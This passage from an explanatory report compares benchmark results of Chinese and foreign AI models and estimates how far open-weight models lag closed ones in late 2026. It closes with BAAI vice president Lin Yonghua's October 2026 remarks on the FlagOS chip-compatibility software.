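| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 | 44 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 83 | 33 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (thinking) | 85 | 20 |
| Qwen3 (thinking) | 78 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | 20 |

The best Chinese model trailed GPT-5 by 6 points on pictures and text, and by 20 points on the olympiad problems. Jiang and colleagues concluded that complex reasoning was still a weakness of Chinese models. This broadly agrees with BAAI's results, in which GPT-5 had its clearest leads on problem solving.

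The two teams ranked individual models differently, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro was joint 22nd of 32 in the Hong Kong team's picture test but led ROME until Gemini 3 Pro arrived. BAAI also left Doubao, the Chinese model that did best in the Hong Kong test, out of its report.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues reported that Doubao 1.5 Pro had come first in an earlier Hong Kong test of text reasoning in Chinese, just ahead of GPT-5 in automatic mode, where the system decides how much reasoning to do. On the olympiad problems, GPT-5 scored less than half as much in automatic mode as in thinking mode, so Doubao's first place in the earlier test gives a poor idea of the gap.

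The school returned to images when Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models in *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告* ("Annual report on image understanding in multimodal models"). Foreign models were still clearly better at logical reasoning. Several Chinese models were among the world's best overall, and Chinese models did especially well on safety and compliance in Chinese settings.

### The gap in late 2026

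There is no known BAAI comparison of Chinese and foreign models after the Gemini 3 Pro update, though BAAI may have presented one at its June 2026 conference. BAAI most recently said that FlagEval covers over 800 models.

The best recent figures come from elsewhere and measure a slightly different gap, between open and closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that is designed for comparisons over time. For each open model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

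The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. China was therefore about three months ahead of the United States in open models, while American companies led overall.

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it has since reached 93. Willison (2026) says in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October. Counting from that date, the model was 52 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. But Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

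The gap looked even smaller on a different Artificial Analysis index. Willison reports that Kimi scored 55 at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53.

Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag of the best open models since January 2026 at four months. The choice of test can change such estimates greatly. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results from 17 benchmarks after DeepSeek-R1's release. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public data and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Contamination or developers tuning their models for well-known tests could explain part of the difference. If so, an index that relies heavily on public tests will make Kimi look closer to the American models than it is.

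### Lin in October 2026

Lin spoke to journalists in Beijing about a different kind of competition on 17 October 2026. The event marked the release of version 2.2 of FlagOS, an open-source software project Lin started that now lets AI models run on chips from 21 companies. Gao Ya (高雅, 2026) reported her remarks in *对话智源研究院副院长林咏华* ("A conversation with BAAI vice president Lin Yonghua").

Lin said that AI developers used to compete only on the size and performance of their models, but now also competed on the software the models run on. This includes the basic routines that carry out a model's calculations, the compilers that translate its code for a particular chip, and the systems that pass data between chips. In her view, the main problem had shifted from getting enough chips to making one team's work on a model usable on all the different chips.

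Lin said a small FlagOS team could adapt a large model to 12 different chips without making its answers worse. Previously, a leading developer often needed a separate team for each chip maker. She acknowledged that the industry had no standard way to measure the savings.

Lin was speaking at a FlagOS launch, and in Gao's account she did not rank Chinese models against foreign ones or mention FlagEval. That does not mean she has stopped working on evaluation. As one example, she said the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash ran at least twice as fast with FlagOS on Huawei's older Ascend 910B chip. She said companies write off such hardware over five years, while new versions of models come out every month.
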